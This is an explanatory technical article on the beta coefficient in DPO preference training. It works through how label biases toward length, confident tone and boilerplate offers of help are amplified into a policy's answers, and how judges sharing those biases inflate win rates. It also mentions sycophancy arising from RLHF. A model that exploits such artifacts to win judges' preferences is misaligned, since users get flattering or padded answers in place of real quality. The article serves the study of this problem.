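# The beta coefficient in Direct Preference Optimization: drift from the reference model and the exploitation of length, confidence and boilerplate

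## The DPO loss, its beta coefficient and what counts as a label artifact

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adjusts a language model to people's preferences. Each training example contains a prompt, two answers and a label that marks one answer as better. Training increases the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. A coefficient, beta, sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting version.

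*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard way to train chat models. RLHF first fits a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, and then trains the language model by trial and error to earn high scores. DPO needs neither the separate network nor the trial and error. It spread quickly. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reported that nine of the top ten models on a public leaderboard of open models had used DPO at some stage of their training.

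The labels reflect more than quality, however. Park and colleagues note that users often rate an eloquent, well-formatted answer highly even when it is less helpful. A model that learns from such ratings can overproduce both eloquence and formatting. Beta affects how much this happens, but published explanations disagree about whether a higher beta increases or reduces it.

### Pairs, policies and drift

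A preference pair is one prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a manual page for the widely used training library TRL, gives a minimal example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the preferred answer is "blue" and the rejected answer is "green". OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, a guide for customers who fine-tune the company's models, gives a more realistic example in which a user asks how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred answer describes morning clouds followed by sunshine and gives the high and low temperatures, while the rejected answer says only that it is not particularly cold. A person or an AI judge such as OpenAI's GPT-4 can label which answer is preferred.

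The policy (a term from reinforcement learning) is the language model being trained. The reference model is a frozen model that the policy is compared against, usually a copy of the policy from before DPO began. For example, a team that starts from a chat model keeps an untouched copy and runs every answer in the data through both the copy and the model being trained.

Each of the two models assigns the answer a log-probability. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. That number is tiny, so it is easier to work with its natural logarithm, which is measured in nats. For example, an answer of forty tokens, each with a probability of one third, has a log-probability of about −44 nats.

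To get from labels to something a model can learn, DPO borrows the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. An answer that scores 2 beats an answer that scores 1 about 73% of the time. So does a 12 against an 11, since only the difference counts. That difference is the log-odds of the choice, the natural logarithm of the ratio of a probability to its complement, and log-odds of 0 mean an even chance. The reward here is simply whatever makes the labellers choose as they do. If they favour long answers, length is part of the reward.

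Drift from the reference model has its own measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average log-ratio of policy to reference probability, taken over answers that the policy itself writes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

If the reference model picks each of two answers half the time and the policy picks the first one 80% of the time, the drift is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.5)+0.2\ln(0.2/0.5)$, or about 0.19 nats. Studies report drift per answer or per token, and the two are easy to mix up. Small shifts at each token can add up to a large total over a hundred-token answer.

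### From the objective to the loss

RLHF and DPO start from the same objective, reward minus beta times KL:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Beta is the penalty, in points of reward, for each nat the policy drifts from the reference model. A policy that has drifted 10 nats loses one point of reward at a beta of 0.1 and five points at 0.5.

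RLHF has to estimate $r$ before it can maximise anything. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this by solving the objective in closed form, which lets them write the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone and cancels when one compares two answers. What remains is a loss that needs only the pairs and the two models. Write $\rho(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ for an answer's log-ratio, $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The loss is then

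$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

It is easier to follow with numbers. Take a single pair partway through training, with these invented log-probabilities:

| | Policy | Reference | Log-ratio | Implicit reward at beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | −42 | −45 | +3 | +0.3 |
| Rejected answer | −41 | −40 | −1 | −0.1 |

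The preferred answer's log-ratio, $\rho(y_w)$, is −42 minus −45, or +3, so the policy now gives that answer about twenty times the probability that the reference does. The same calculation for the rejected answer gives −1. The difference between the two log-ratios is the margin, 4 nats, which measures how much more strongly the policy favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than the reference does. Multiplying the margin by a beta of 0.1 gives log-odds of 0.4, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.60 that the preferred answer wins. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, 0.51. Before training, the policy and reference are identical, so the margin is zero, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Training lowers the average loss over many pairs.

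The last column of the table is the implicit reward, beta times the log-ratio. This is the score that DPO in effect learns for an answer. It measures how much the answer's probability has changed since the start of training, not how probable the answer is now. In the example, the implicit rewards already rank the pair correctly, although the rejected answer is still more probable under the policy (−41 against −42). *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) found a wide gap of this kind in practice. After DPO at a beta of 0.1, the implicit rewards of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters agreed with the labels on 72% of held-out pairs, while its plain probabilities agreed on 49.5%, which is about chance.

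If beta rises to 0.5 and everything else stays the same, the margin of 4 becomes log-odds of 2, a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. At a beta of 0.1, the policy would need a margin of 20 to bring the loss that low. Each nat of margin counts for less when beta is low, so the policy has to move further from the reference model to fit the labels equally well. Beta doesn't set a limit on drift, however, because the loss has no separate KL term and its ratios are computed on the answers in the dataset, not on those the policy later generates. The actual drift has to be measured after training.

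Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and their summaries. They tried values from 0.05 to 5 in a small experiment on film reviews, but wrote that they had not meaningfully tuned beta for the summarisation runs. Hugging Face's library still uses 0.1 as its default, and *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a manual page from the training-tool provider Thinking Machines, recommends starting with it.

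### Label artifacts

A label artifact is a surface feature that predicts which answer labelers preferred without making the answer better. Extra length is the familiar example, as when labelers prefer a summary that makes its point twice to one that makes it once. A confident tone can also be an artifact, as when they prefer an answer that states a guess as fact to one that admits doubt. Boilerplate can be one too, such as praise for the question at the start or an offer of further help at the end.

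The hard part of the definition is "without making the answer better". In OpenAI's San Francisco pair, the preferred answer is longer because it contains a forecast, and few people would call that extra length an artifact. But the DPO loss has no term for the reason behind a label. If the preferred answers in a dataset tend to be longer, the policy can lower its loss by making long answers more probable, whether or not the added text is useful. The difference in length can be small. In the two datasets that Park and colleagues examined, preferred answers were only three or four tokens longer on average than rejected ones.

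An example in the appendix of the original DPO paper shows length, confidence and boilerplate in a single answer. The prompt asks for help with an essay on the Civil Rights Movement. The answer that a human labeller had preferred is short and hedged. It first doubts whether the assistant can write an essay, then asks what the main points should be. The DPO policy instead wrote a confident paragraph of history that wrongly described African Americans as "the dominant racial and ethnic group in the United States" at the time. It then offered to write the essay, asked a string of questions and began a second offer before reaching its length limit. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the policy's answer for its detail and suggested topics. That preference may be partly justified, since the user did want an essay. Rafailov and colleagues chose this single sample to illustrate the judge's decisions,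 so it doesn't show how often such answers win.

Over-optimisation occurs when further training or drift raises the learned score while the real quality of answers stalls or falls. The term comes from RLHF, where a separate reward model produces the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended it to DPO, which has no separate reward model and takes the score from the policy itself.

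### Win rate, and judges who share the labellers' tastes

Real quality is hard to observe, so most studies use a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the policy's answer to a fixed opponent's. In the original summarisation test, GPT-4 compared the DPO policy's summaries with human-written ones and preferred the policy's about 61% of the time. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, uses 805 instructions. The model under test and GPT-4 Turbo both answer each instruction, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). A model compared with itself scores 50%.

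A judge can serve as a check on the labels only if its errors differ from the labellers'. If both favour long answers, the policy learns from the labels to write longer answers, the judge prefers them, and the win rate rises with no gain in quality. The labeller and the judge can even be versions of the same model. Liu, Liu and Cohan trained on UltraFeedback, 64,000 pairs scored by GPT-4, and evaluated on AlpacaEval, where the judge is also a GPT-4 model. This arrangement is common, and it is why they mainly report length-corrected scores.

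Rafailov and colleagues met this problem in their own human study, which compared summaries from DPO and PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries in 58% of comparisons. GPT-4 chose them in 47% when asked only which summary was better, and in 54% when also asked to look for concision, so the wording of the prompt changed which method won. With the first prompt, GPT-4 tended to choose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The paper's main results use the prompt that mentions concision.

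The length-controlled win rate of Dubois and colleagues attacks the same bias with statistics. They fit a regression to the judge's decisions, in which the log-odds that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ are a sum of three parts:

$$(\theta_m-\theta_b)+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}_m-\mathrm{len}_b}{\mathrm{std}(\mathrm{len}_m-\mathrm{len}_b)}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x.$$

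The first part represents the model's general strength, the second the difference in length, and the third the difficulty of the instruction. Because of the tanh in the second part, each further increase in length has less effect. Setting the length part to zero and averaging over the instructions estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

Dubois and colleagues tested length control by asking one GPT-4 model for concise answers and then for detailed ones. Its ordinary win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled rate rose from 41.9% to 51.6%. Some of the remaining gap may be real, because a terse answer can leave out something useful. Length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

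But the correction only accounts for length. If an assured tone or a friendly closing line sways the judge, that effect remains in the corrected score except to the extent that it correlates with length. Agreement with public votes doesn't rule out such biases either, since the voters may also judge by surface features, as Dubois and colleagues acknowledge.

### Which way beta works

A higher beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model, because beta sets how heavily the objective penalizes drift. At the extreme the policy does not move at all, so Liu, Liu and Cohan list the untouched starting model in their results as the run with infinite beta. Most manuals agree. Hugging Face writes that "Higher β means less deviation from the reference model". OpenAI, which is now winding down its fine-tuning platform, allows values from 0 to 2 and describes high ones as more conservative and low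 ones as more aggressive. AWS warns in its instructions for tuning its Nova models that a beta between 0.01 and 0.05 risks divergence from the reference.

Some explanations say the opposite. The manual for EasyDeL, another training library, says higher values of beta "make training focus more on preference matching", which a reader can only take to mean more aggressive updating. Other descriptions are not wrong but could lead to the same mistake. AWS's SageMaker documentation describes beta as controlling "how strongly the model enforces preference rankings". The Hugging Face page that gives the right direction also calls beta the strength of the preference signal, and Thinking Machines combines both ideas, saying that beta "controls preference strength (higher = more conservative)". Someone who wants a less wordy policy and thinks beta sets the strength of the preferences will lower it,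 which makes the policy wordier.

A higher beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model, but it also scales up the updates, most clearly at the start of training, because beta is a factor in the gradient of the loss. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) related implicit rewards to the length of answers and found that length explains a larger share of what the policy learns when it is kept close to the reference model.

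Length can account for a larger share of the policy's change at a high beta, where the change is small, even though the amount of added length grows as beta falls. When Park and colleagues trained policies at betas of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, the smaller values gave longer answers on average.

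## Theory: how a small bias in the labels becomes a large bias in the answers

The exact solution to the objective behind DPO shows how a bias in the labels as small as three or four extra tokens can become a strong bias in the policy's answers.

### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, the objective is the average reward minus beta times the KL divergence. KL is itself an average over the policy's answers, so the two parts fit into one sum:

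$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

The reward can move inside the logarithm, because $r=\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$. The sum then equals $-\beta$ times the average of $\log\big(\pi/(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta})\big)$. The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that its values don't add up to 1. Dividing by their total, $Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, fixes that and gives

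$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In terms of this distribution, the objective is $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy does not affect the first term. The KL in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the full proof.

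The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by the exponential of its reward divided by beta. One extra point of reward makes an answer about 2.7 times as probable relative to other answers when beta is 1, 7.4 times when beta is 0.5, and about 22,000 times when beta is 0.1.

### From 60% of the labels to 98% of the answers

Take two answers that are equally good, except that one ends with an offer of further help. Labellers choose the one with the offer somewhat more often, with log-odds $c$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its reward is then higher by $c$. In the ratio of the two optimal probabilities $Z(x)$ cancels, which leaves

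$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{with})}{\pi^*(\text{without})}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{with})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{without})}\times e^{c/\beta}.$$

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) gives the same factor for a bias that all annotators share. Since $e^c$ is the odds in the labels, the policy's odds are the label odds raised to the power $1/\beta$, times the reference odds. At a beta of 0.1, the label odds are raised to the tenth power.

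Suppose the labels favour the offer 60 to 40, so the odds are 1.5 and $c$ is 0.41. The table gives the share of the optimal policy's answers that end with an offer when the reference model's share is 50% and when it is 10%.

| Beta | Label odds to the power 1/beta | Reference rate 50% | Reference rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 87% |
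| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

At a beta of 1 and a reference rate of 50%, the policy reproduces the labellers' split. At DPO's usual default of 0.1, a preference held by six labellers in ten becomes near-universal behaviour. Even a 52 to 48 split would raise the rate from 50% to 69% at that beta, and to 83% at 0.05. A lower reference rate delays the change but doesn't prevent it. Ferrara and colleagues saw similar growth when they planted a bias in a set of labels, with the favoured attribute rising from about half of the policy's answers to at least 96%.

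The formula amplifies real quality by the same rule as artifacts, which is why DPO works at all. But a strong preference saturates before a weak one. Suppose labellers prefer correct answers 70 to 30 and, independently, long answers 60 to 40, and the reference model is correct half the time and long half the time. At a beta of 0.2, the optimal policy is correct 98.6% of the time and long 88% of the time. Halving beta to 0.1 adds 1.4 percentage points of correctness and 10 points of length. Past a certain drift, there is little quality left to gain, but the weaker biases can still grow. If the extra length makes the answers at all worse for readers, this is over-optimisation, and it occurs here even with a perfectly fitted reward and unlimited data.

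The strength of a given beta also depends on how much labellers agree. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect on the optimum as dividing beta by that constant. In DPO, the labels set the scale of the reward. A 60 to 40 split corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41 and a 90 to 10 split to 2.2, so a beta of 0.1 holds the model less closely to the reference when labellers mostly agree than when the labels are noisy. A team that copies beta from someone else's recipe but uses different data may therefore get quite a different amount of drift.

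### The price of an attribute in nats

The KL penalty is weak protection against artifacts because an artifact is a small change in the units that KL measures.

Suppose a share $q$ of the reference model's answers have some attribute. The policy that always shows the attribute with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model drops the answers that lack it and multiplies the probability of each remaining answer by $1/q$. Every log-ratio is then $\ln(1/q)$, and so is the KL divergence. This is 0.69 nats per answer if half of the reference model's answers have the attribute, 2.3 nats if a tenth do, and 4.6 nats if a hundredth do, whether an answer has twenty tokens or two thousand.

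At a beta of 0.1, the penalty for those 0.69 nats is 0.069 points of reward. If the labels split 60 to 40, moving from half to always raises the expected reward by half of 0.41, or about 0.20 points. This gain is so much larger than the penalty that the policy moves nearly all the way. At a beta of 0.5, the penalty for the full move would be 0.35 points, which is more than the gain, so the optimum is 69%.

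Measured drift is far larger than the drift needed to make one attribute universal. In experiments by Ferrara and colleagues, a small Qwen model trained with DPO on human labels drifted 0.033 nats per token over answers of about 385 tokens, or roughly 13 nats per answer. That is enough to make about eighteen independent attributes universal if each initially appeared in half of answers. A cap on total drift doesn't determine which attributes change, and a stylistic habit that labellers like and that requires little drift is among the best uses of it.

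### Features that move with the reward

The two-answer example has a general form that also covers features such as length, which come in degrees. Let $g(x,y)$ be any measurable feature of an answer. Differentiating the optimal policy's average of $g$ with respect to $1/\beta$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(g,r).$$

As $1/\beta$ rises, the average of a feature changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward over the policy's current answers. For the offer of help, this covariance is $c\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of current answers that include the offer. It starts at 0.10 when $p$ is one half, which matches the rise from 50% to 60% as beta falls from infinity to 1. It shrinks towards zero as $p$ nears 100%, and it also starts near zero if the reference model almost never makes the offer.

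In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this covariance to explain why chat models come to agree with users' mistaken beliefs. They prove that, for any beta, the feature's total shift from the reference model exactly equals the covariance between the feature and the weight $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers, divided by the average weight. Their formulas use beta for what DPO calls $1/\beta$, so a larger beta means more drift in their notation. This difference may be one source of the contradictory explanations of beta.

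A feature can grow without any labeller rewarding it if it tends to occur with something they do reward. Suppose labellers care only about detail and prefer detailed answers 60 to 40, and detailed answers are 80 tokens longer than bare ones. If half of the reference model's answers are detailed, the optimal policy at a beta of 0.1 writes 39 more tokens on average than the reference model. Whether those tokens are an artifact depends on whether the detail was worth having, which the covariance does not measure.

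The covariance can also change sign as beta falls. Shapira and colleagues show that a few very high-scoring answers can reverse the direction of a shift. In an invented example, every hedged answer scores 1, while 90% of confident answers score 0 and the other 10% score 2. Confident answers are worse on average. If the reference model is confident half the time, the optimal policy is confident in only 38% of answers at a beta of 1. At a beta of 0.1, it is confident in 99.95%, because the few confident answers that score 2 get a very large exponential weight. An artifact that shrinks in a trial at a high beta can therefore dominate at a low one.

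### Why labels cannot reveal a bias that everyone shares

The training data cannot show which part of the reward is quality and which is bias. If one labeller favours long answers and another favours short ones, their choices partly cancel, and careless mistakes average out as labels accumulate. But a systematic shift in judgement persists and enters the learned reward, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains.

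Comparing two imaginary worlds shows why no amount of labelling can expose such a shift. In one, an offer of further help makes an answer better by $c$ points, and every labeller judges quality perfectly. In the other, the offer is worthless, but every labeller gives it $c$ points because it sounds polite. The probability of each label depends only on the difference between the scores that labellers perceive for a pair of answers, and that difference is the same in both worlds. Testing on held-back labels doesn't help either, since both explanations predict them equally well.

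Ferrara and colleagues prove a more exact version, in which each labeller has a personal bias towards the attribute. If comparisons judged in common link the labellers together, their votes are enough to determine how their biases differ, but not the average bias. This is because lowering every labeller's bias by the same amount, and adding that amount to the attribute's true value, leaves the probability of every vote unchanged. The differences between labellers, which the votes can determine, cannot enter the policy because its input does not include who supplied a label. Lamparth and colleagues reach the same conclusion about rewards in general, finding that preference data may fail to distinguish a spurious feature from a relevant one, whatever the sample size.

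DPO also has a harmless ambiguity of this sort. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the labels nor, as Rafailov and colleagues proved, the optimal policy. Reclassifying bias as quality does change the optimal policy, by the factor $e^{c/\beta}$. At a beta of 0.1 and a 60 to 40 split, the optimal policies for the two worlds differ 58-fold in their odds of making the offer, and DPO always trains the policy suited to the first world. Telling the two worlds apart requires information from outside the labels. Ferrara and colleagues suggest fixing a target rate for the attribute, or collecting a few judgements from people known to be free of the bias. They call the choice of target normative.

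### Labels that never conflict

Labellers disagreed in the examples so far, and the amplification formula depends on that. If they always choose the same answer, the label odds are infinite, and they remain infinite when raised to the power $1/\beta$. Azar and colleagues made this objection to DPO in 2023. When one answer always beats another, the Bradley–Terry model can fit the labels only with an infinite difference in reward, so the optimal policy never gives the losing answer at any beta. The KL penalty restrains the policy less as the labels get closer to unanimous.

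People are seldom unanimous about which of two answers is better, but a small sample of them often is. If 80% of people would prefer one answer and three of them label the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three choose it. With a single label, there can be no disagreement. When every label favors the same answer, the loss has no minimum at any finite margin between the two answers, so further training can always lower it. A higher beta reduces how far the model must move from the reference model to reach a given loss, but the loss still has no minimum.

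Azar and colleagues demonstrated this on a toy problem with three possible answers and one label for each of the three pairs, with the labels ranking the answers consistently. They trained a policy for 18,000 steps at several strengths of regularisation, and DPO always ended with all the probability on the top answer. They suggest that ordinary RLHF suffers less because its reward model never quite fits the labels, which keeps the rewards finite, and that DPO loses this accidental protection.

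Their remedy, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), has the policy maximise the probability of winning a comparison, which cannot exceed 1, rather than the log-odds that DPO in effect uses, which can grow without limit. The IPO loss pulls the margin of each pair towards a fixed target, $1/(2\beta)$, and penalises overshooting it. With two answers, a reference model that produces each half the time and unanimous labels, the optimal IPO policy produces the winning answer with probability $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$. This is 62% at a beta of 1 and 73% at 0.5, whereas DPO would go to 100% at both.

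IPO offers much less protection against a weak bias. For the 60 to 40 split, its optimum in the same two-answer setting is $\sigma(0.1/\beta)$, or 73% at a beta of 0.1. DPO's optimum is 98% at that beta, but it is also 73% if beta is raised to 0.4. Near an even split, a probability changes about a quarter as fast as its log-odds, so IPO behaves there like DPO with beta multiplied by four. It has a real advantage over DPO only when the labels are close to unanimous. In their 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues usually measured less drift under IPO at equal beta, which agrees with the general direction of these results.

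How much the objection matters for label artifacts depends on what the network learns from each pair. Across a dataset, the longer answer wins some comparisons and loses others. If the policy has learned only a general preference for length, the labels therefore conflict, and the odds stay finite, as the amplification formula predicts. A large network can also memorise individual pairs. Each pair has a single label, so nothing in the loss then limits the margins. Real training probably involves some of both.

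### A penalty that grows with the ratio

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, attribute the weakness to the KL divergence itself. The labels mostly concern answers that the reference model tends to write, so the learned reward for answers it rarely writes rests on little evidence and may be badly wrong. The KL penalty depends only on the logarithm of the ratio between policy and reference probability, so an answer whose reward is wrongly high can become vastly more probable while the penalty stays modest. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ratio can reach the order of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at a beta of 0.1.

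Chi-squared preference optimization adds a second penalty, the chi-squared divergence. Let $z$ be the policy's probability of an answer divided by the reference model's. The divergence is half the average squared difference between $z$ and 1, taken over the reference model's answers. Apart from a safeguard that clips extreme values, adding it takes a one-line change to the DPO loss, which replaces $\log z$ with $z+\log z$. For large $z$, the first term dominates, so the penalty grows in proportion to $z$ itself. The largest possible $z$ falls to the order of $1+1/\beta$, or 11 at a beta of 0.1.

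For a label artifact, the benefit depends on how common the attribute was at the start. Raising the attribute's rate from $q$ to 1 produces a chi-squared divergence of $(1-q)/(2q)$.

| Reference rate | KL cost of always showing the attribute | Chi-squared cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 49.5 |

With the 60 to 40 labels and a beta of 0.1, an attribute that appears in 10% of the reference model's answers rises to 33% under the combined penalty, compared with 87% under KL alone. One that starts at 50% still reaches 92%, compared with 98%. The combined penalty therefore limits attributes that are rare in the reference model's answers but has little effect on those that are already common.

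Huang and colleagues' own example concerns missing evidence. There are four possible answers. The reference model gives a safe answer, worth half a point, half the time. Two rare answers, one worth a full point and the other nothing, each have a probability of $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of labelled pairs. The fourth answer is also worth nothing and takes up the remaining probability. There is a fair chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, which then don't show which of the two is better. If the learned reward favours the wrong one, with $n=100$ and a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy under KL gives the worthless rare answer 60% of the time, up from 0.5%. Under the combined penalty it does so about 3% of the time and gives the safe answer 93% of the time. DPO does best with a beta of around 0.2, where it gives the safe answer about 83% of the time. At higher values it stays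 too close to the reference model, which often gives a worthless answer.

Huang and colleagues prove that their method competes with any policy whose answers the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. They measure performance by the reward that generates the labels. If labellers share a preference for length, that reward includes length, so the guarantee includes satisfying that preference. Neither the chi-squared penalty nor IPO solves the identifiability problem, because both limit how a policy responds to sparse or one-sided evidence, while a shared bias is supported by plenty of evidence.

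### What the theory assumes

The percentages above are for a policy that can set each answer's probability separately and has reached the exact optimum. The calculation also relies on the assumptions that the Bradley–Terry model describes the labellers and that an attribute adds the same amount to every answer's score. The second assumption may fail in practice, because a labeller may like one offer of help in an answer but dislike three.

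With finite data, a policy can minimise the loss without being the optimal policy. The 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues includes a case with three possible answers and two labels, one preferring the first answer to the second and one the reverse. The loss is at its minimum whenever the policy has changed the probabilities of those two answers by the same factor relative to the reference. The loss is the same whether the two answers share all the probability or nearly all of it has gone to the third, which no labeller saw. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so many policies fit them equally well, and some of these favour text unlike anything in the data. Which policy results depends on the network and the course of training.

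The most important assumption is that training reaches the optimum. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, stress that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training. A run begins at the reference model and stops when the data or the budget runs out. At a beta of 0.1, reaching the optimum means shifting the log-odds by 4 nats, which raises the offer of help from 50% to 98%. At 0.05, it means shifting them by 8. A short run may complete only part of the required shift, while a long one that memorises its pairs may exceed it.

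The optimum doesn't explain why length accounts for a larger share of what the policy learns when the policy stays close to the reference model. For answers to a single prompt, the optimal log-ratio is the reward divided by beta, minus a constant. Changing beta scales all the differences in log-ratio between answers by the same factor, so on a fixed set of answers length should explain the same share of them at every beta. Rafailov and colleagues sampled new answers from each trained policy, which may account for part of the discrepancy. They hypothesize that a policy that can't move far from the reference model relies more on simple features such as length.

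## Measurements of training runs: beta also sets the size of each update

A lower beta moves the optimal policy further from the reference model, but beta also affects how close a training run gets to that optimum. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained one model at fourteen values of beta. Drift grew as beta fell to about 0.0025, then shrank as beta fell further.

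### Two effects in one gradient

Training changes a network's weights in small steps. Each step follows the gradient, the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and a setting called the learning rate scales its length. For a single pair with margin $\Delta$, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, which equals $\log(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$. Its derivative with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta}=-\beta\,\frac{e^{-\beta\Delta}}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

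The minus sign means that a larger margin lowers the loss. The size of the derivative, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, scales the pair's contribution to the policy's gradient.

Beta appears twice in the gradient of the DPO loss. The beta in front scales every update. Before training, the margin is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so each pair has a weight of $\beta/2$. The beta inside the logistic function determines how quickly this weight falls as the margin grows. The weight drops to a fifth of its starting value at a margin of 22 nats when beta is 0.1, but only at 2,200 nats when beta is 0.001. Rafailov and colleagues gave the same gradient in the original DPO paper, but their explanation focuses on how the logistic function gives more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly.

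| Margin of the pair | Pull at beta 0.001 | Pull at beta 0.01 | Pull at beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.0005 | 0.0045 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.000005 |

At the start of training, a beta of 0.1 produces by far the largest updates. Once the margin reaches 100, its updates are close to zero, and a beta of 0.01 produces the largest. The lowest beta's updates have hardly shrunk by then, but they were tiny to begin with.

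### Where training stops

Kruzhilov models the end of training with a threshold, tau. Once a pair's pull falls below tau, further updates from it are too small to matter. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)=\tau$ gives $e^{\beta\Delta}=\beta/\tau-1$, so the margin stops growing at

$$\Delta^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right).$$

Nobody sets tau directly. It combines several things that bring a run to a halt: the random noise from training on small batches, the usual decline of the learning rate towards the end, and the limited number of steps. In Kruzhilov's main experiment it came to about 0.0006, which gives these margins:

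| Beta | Pull at the start | Margin at which training stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | no movement |
| 0.0028 | 0.0014 | about 460 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | about 275 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | about 51 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | about 13 |

When beta is at most twice tau, the pull is below the threshold from the first step and the policy stays at the reference model. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. The margin is largest when beta is about 4.6 times tau, which is 0.0028 here, and shrinks as beta rises further. For beta between 0.01 and 0.5, a lower value gives a larger margin, as the manuals say, but a fiftyfold reduction enlarges the margin only about twentyfold.

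The peak's location depends on the learning rate, because tau is inversely proportional to it. In this model, cutting the learning rate to a tenth would raise tau to 0.006 and move the peak to a beta of about 0.028. A run at a beta of 0.01 would then barely change the policy.

### The HelpSteer3 experiment

Kruzhilov tested the formula by training Qwen3-4B, an open chat model with 4 billion parameters, on HelpSteer3, a public dataset with 36,299 human-labelled training pairs. He used plain gradient descent at one learning rate for six epochs (passes through the data) and trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to save memory. The first comparison covered four betas, with five runs at each.

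At the first logged step, the gradient was proportional to beta to within about 2% across a twentyfold range, as expected from the derivative. By the end of training, KL was 0.83 nats per token at a beta of 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01, so the lower of these two betas gave more drift. But KL was only 0.35 at 0.001 and 0.04 at 0.0005. KL was higher at 0.002 than at 0.01 only after the third epoch, so a shorter experiment could have led to the opposite conclusion about these two values.

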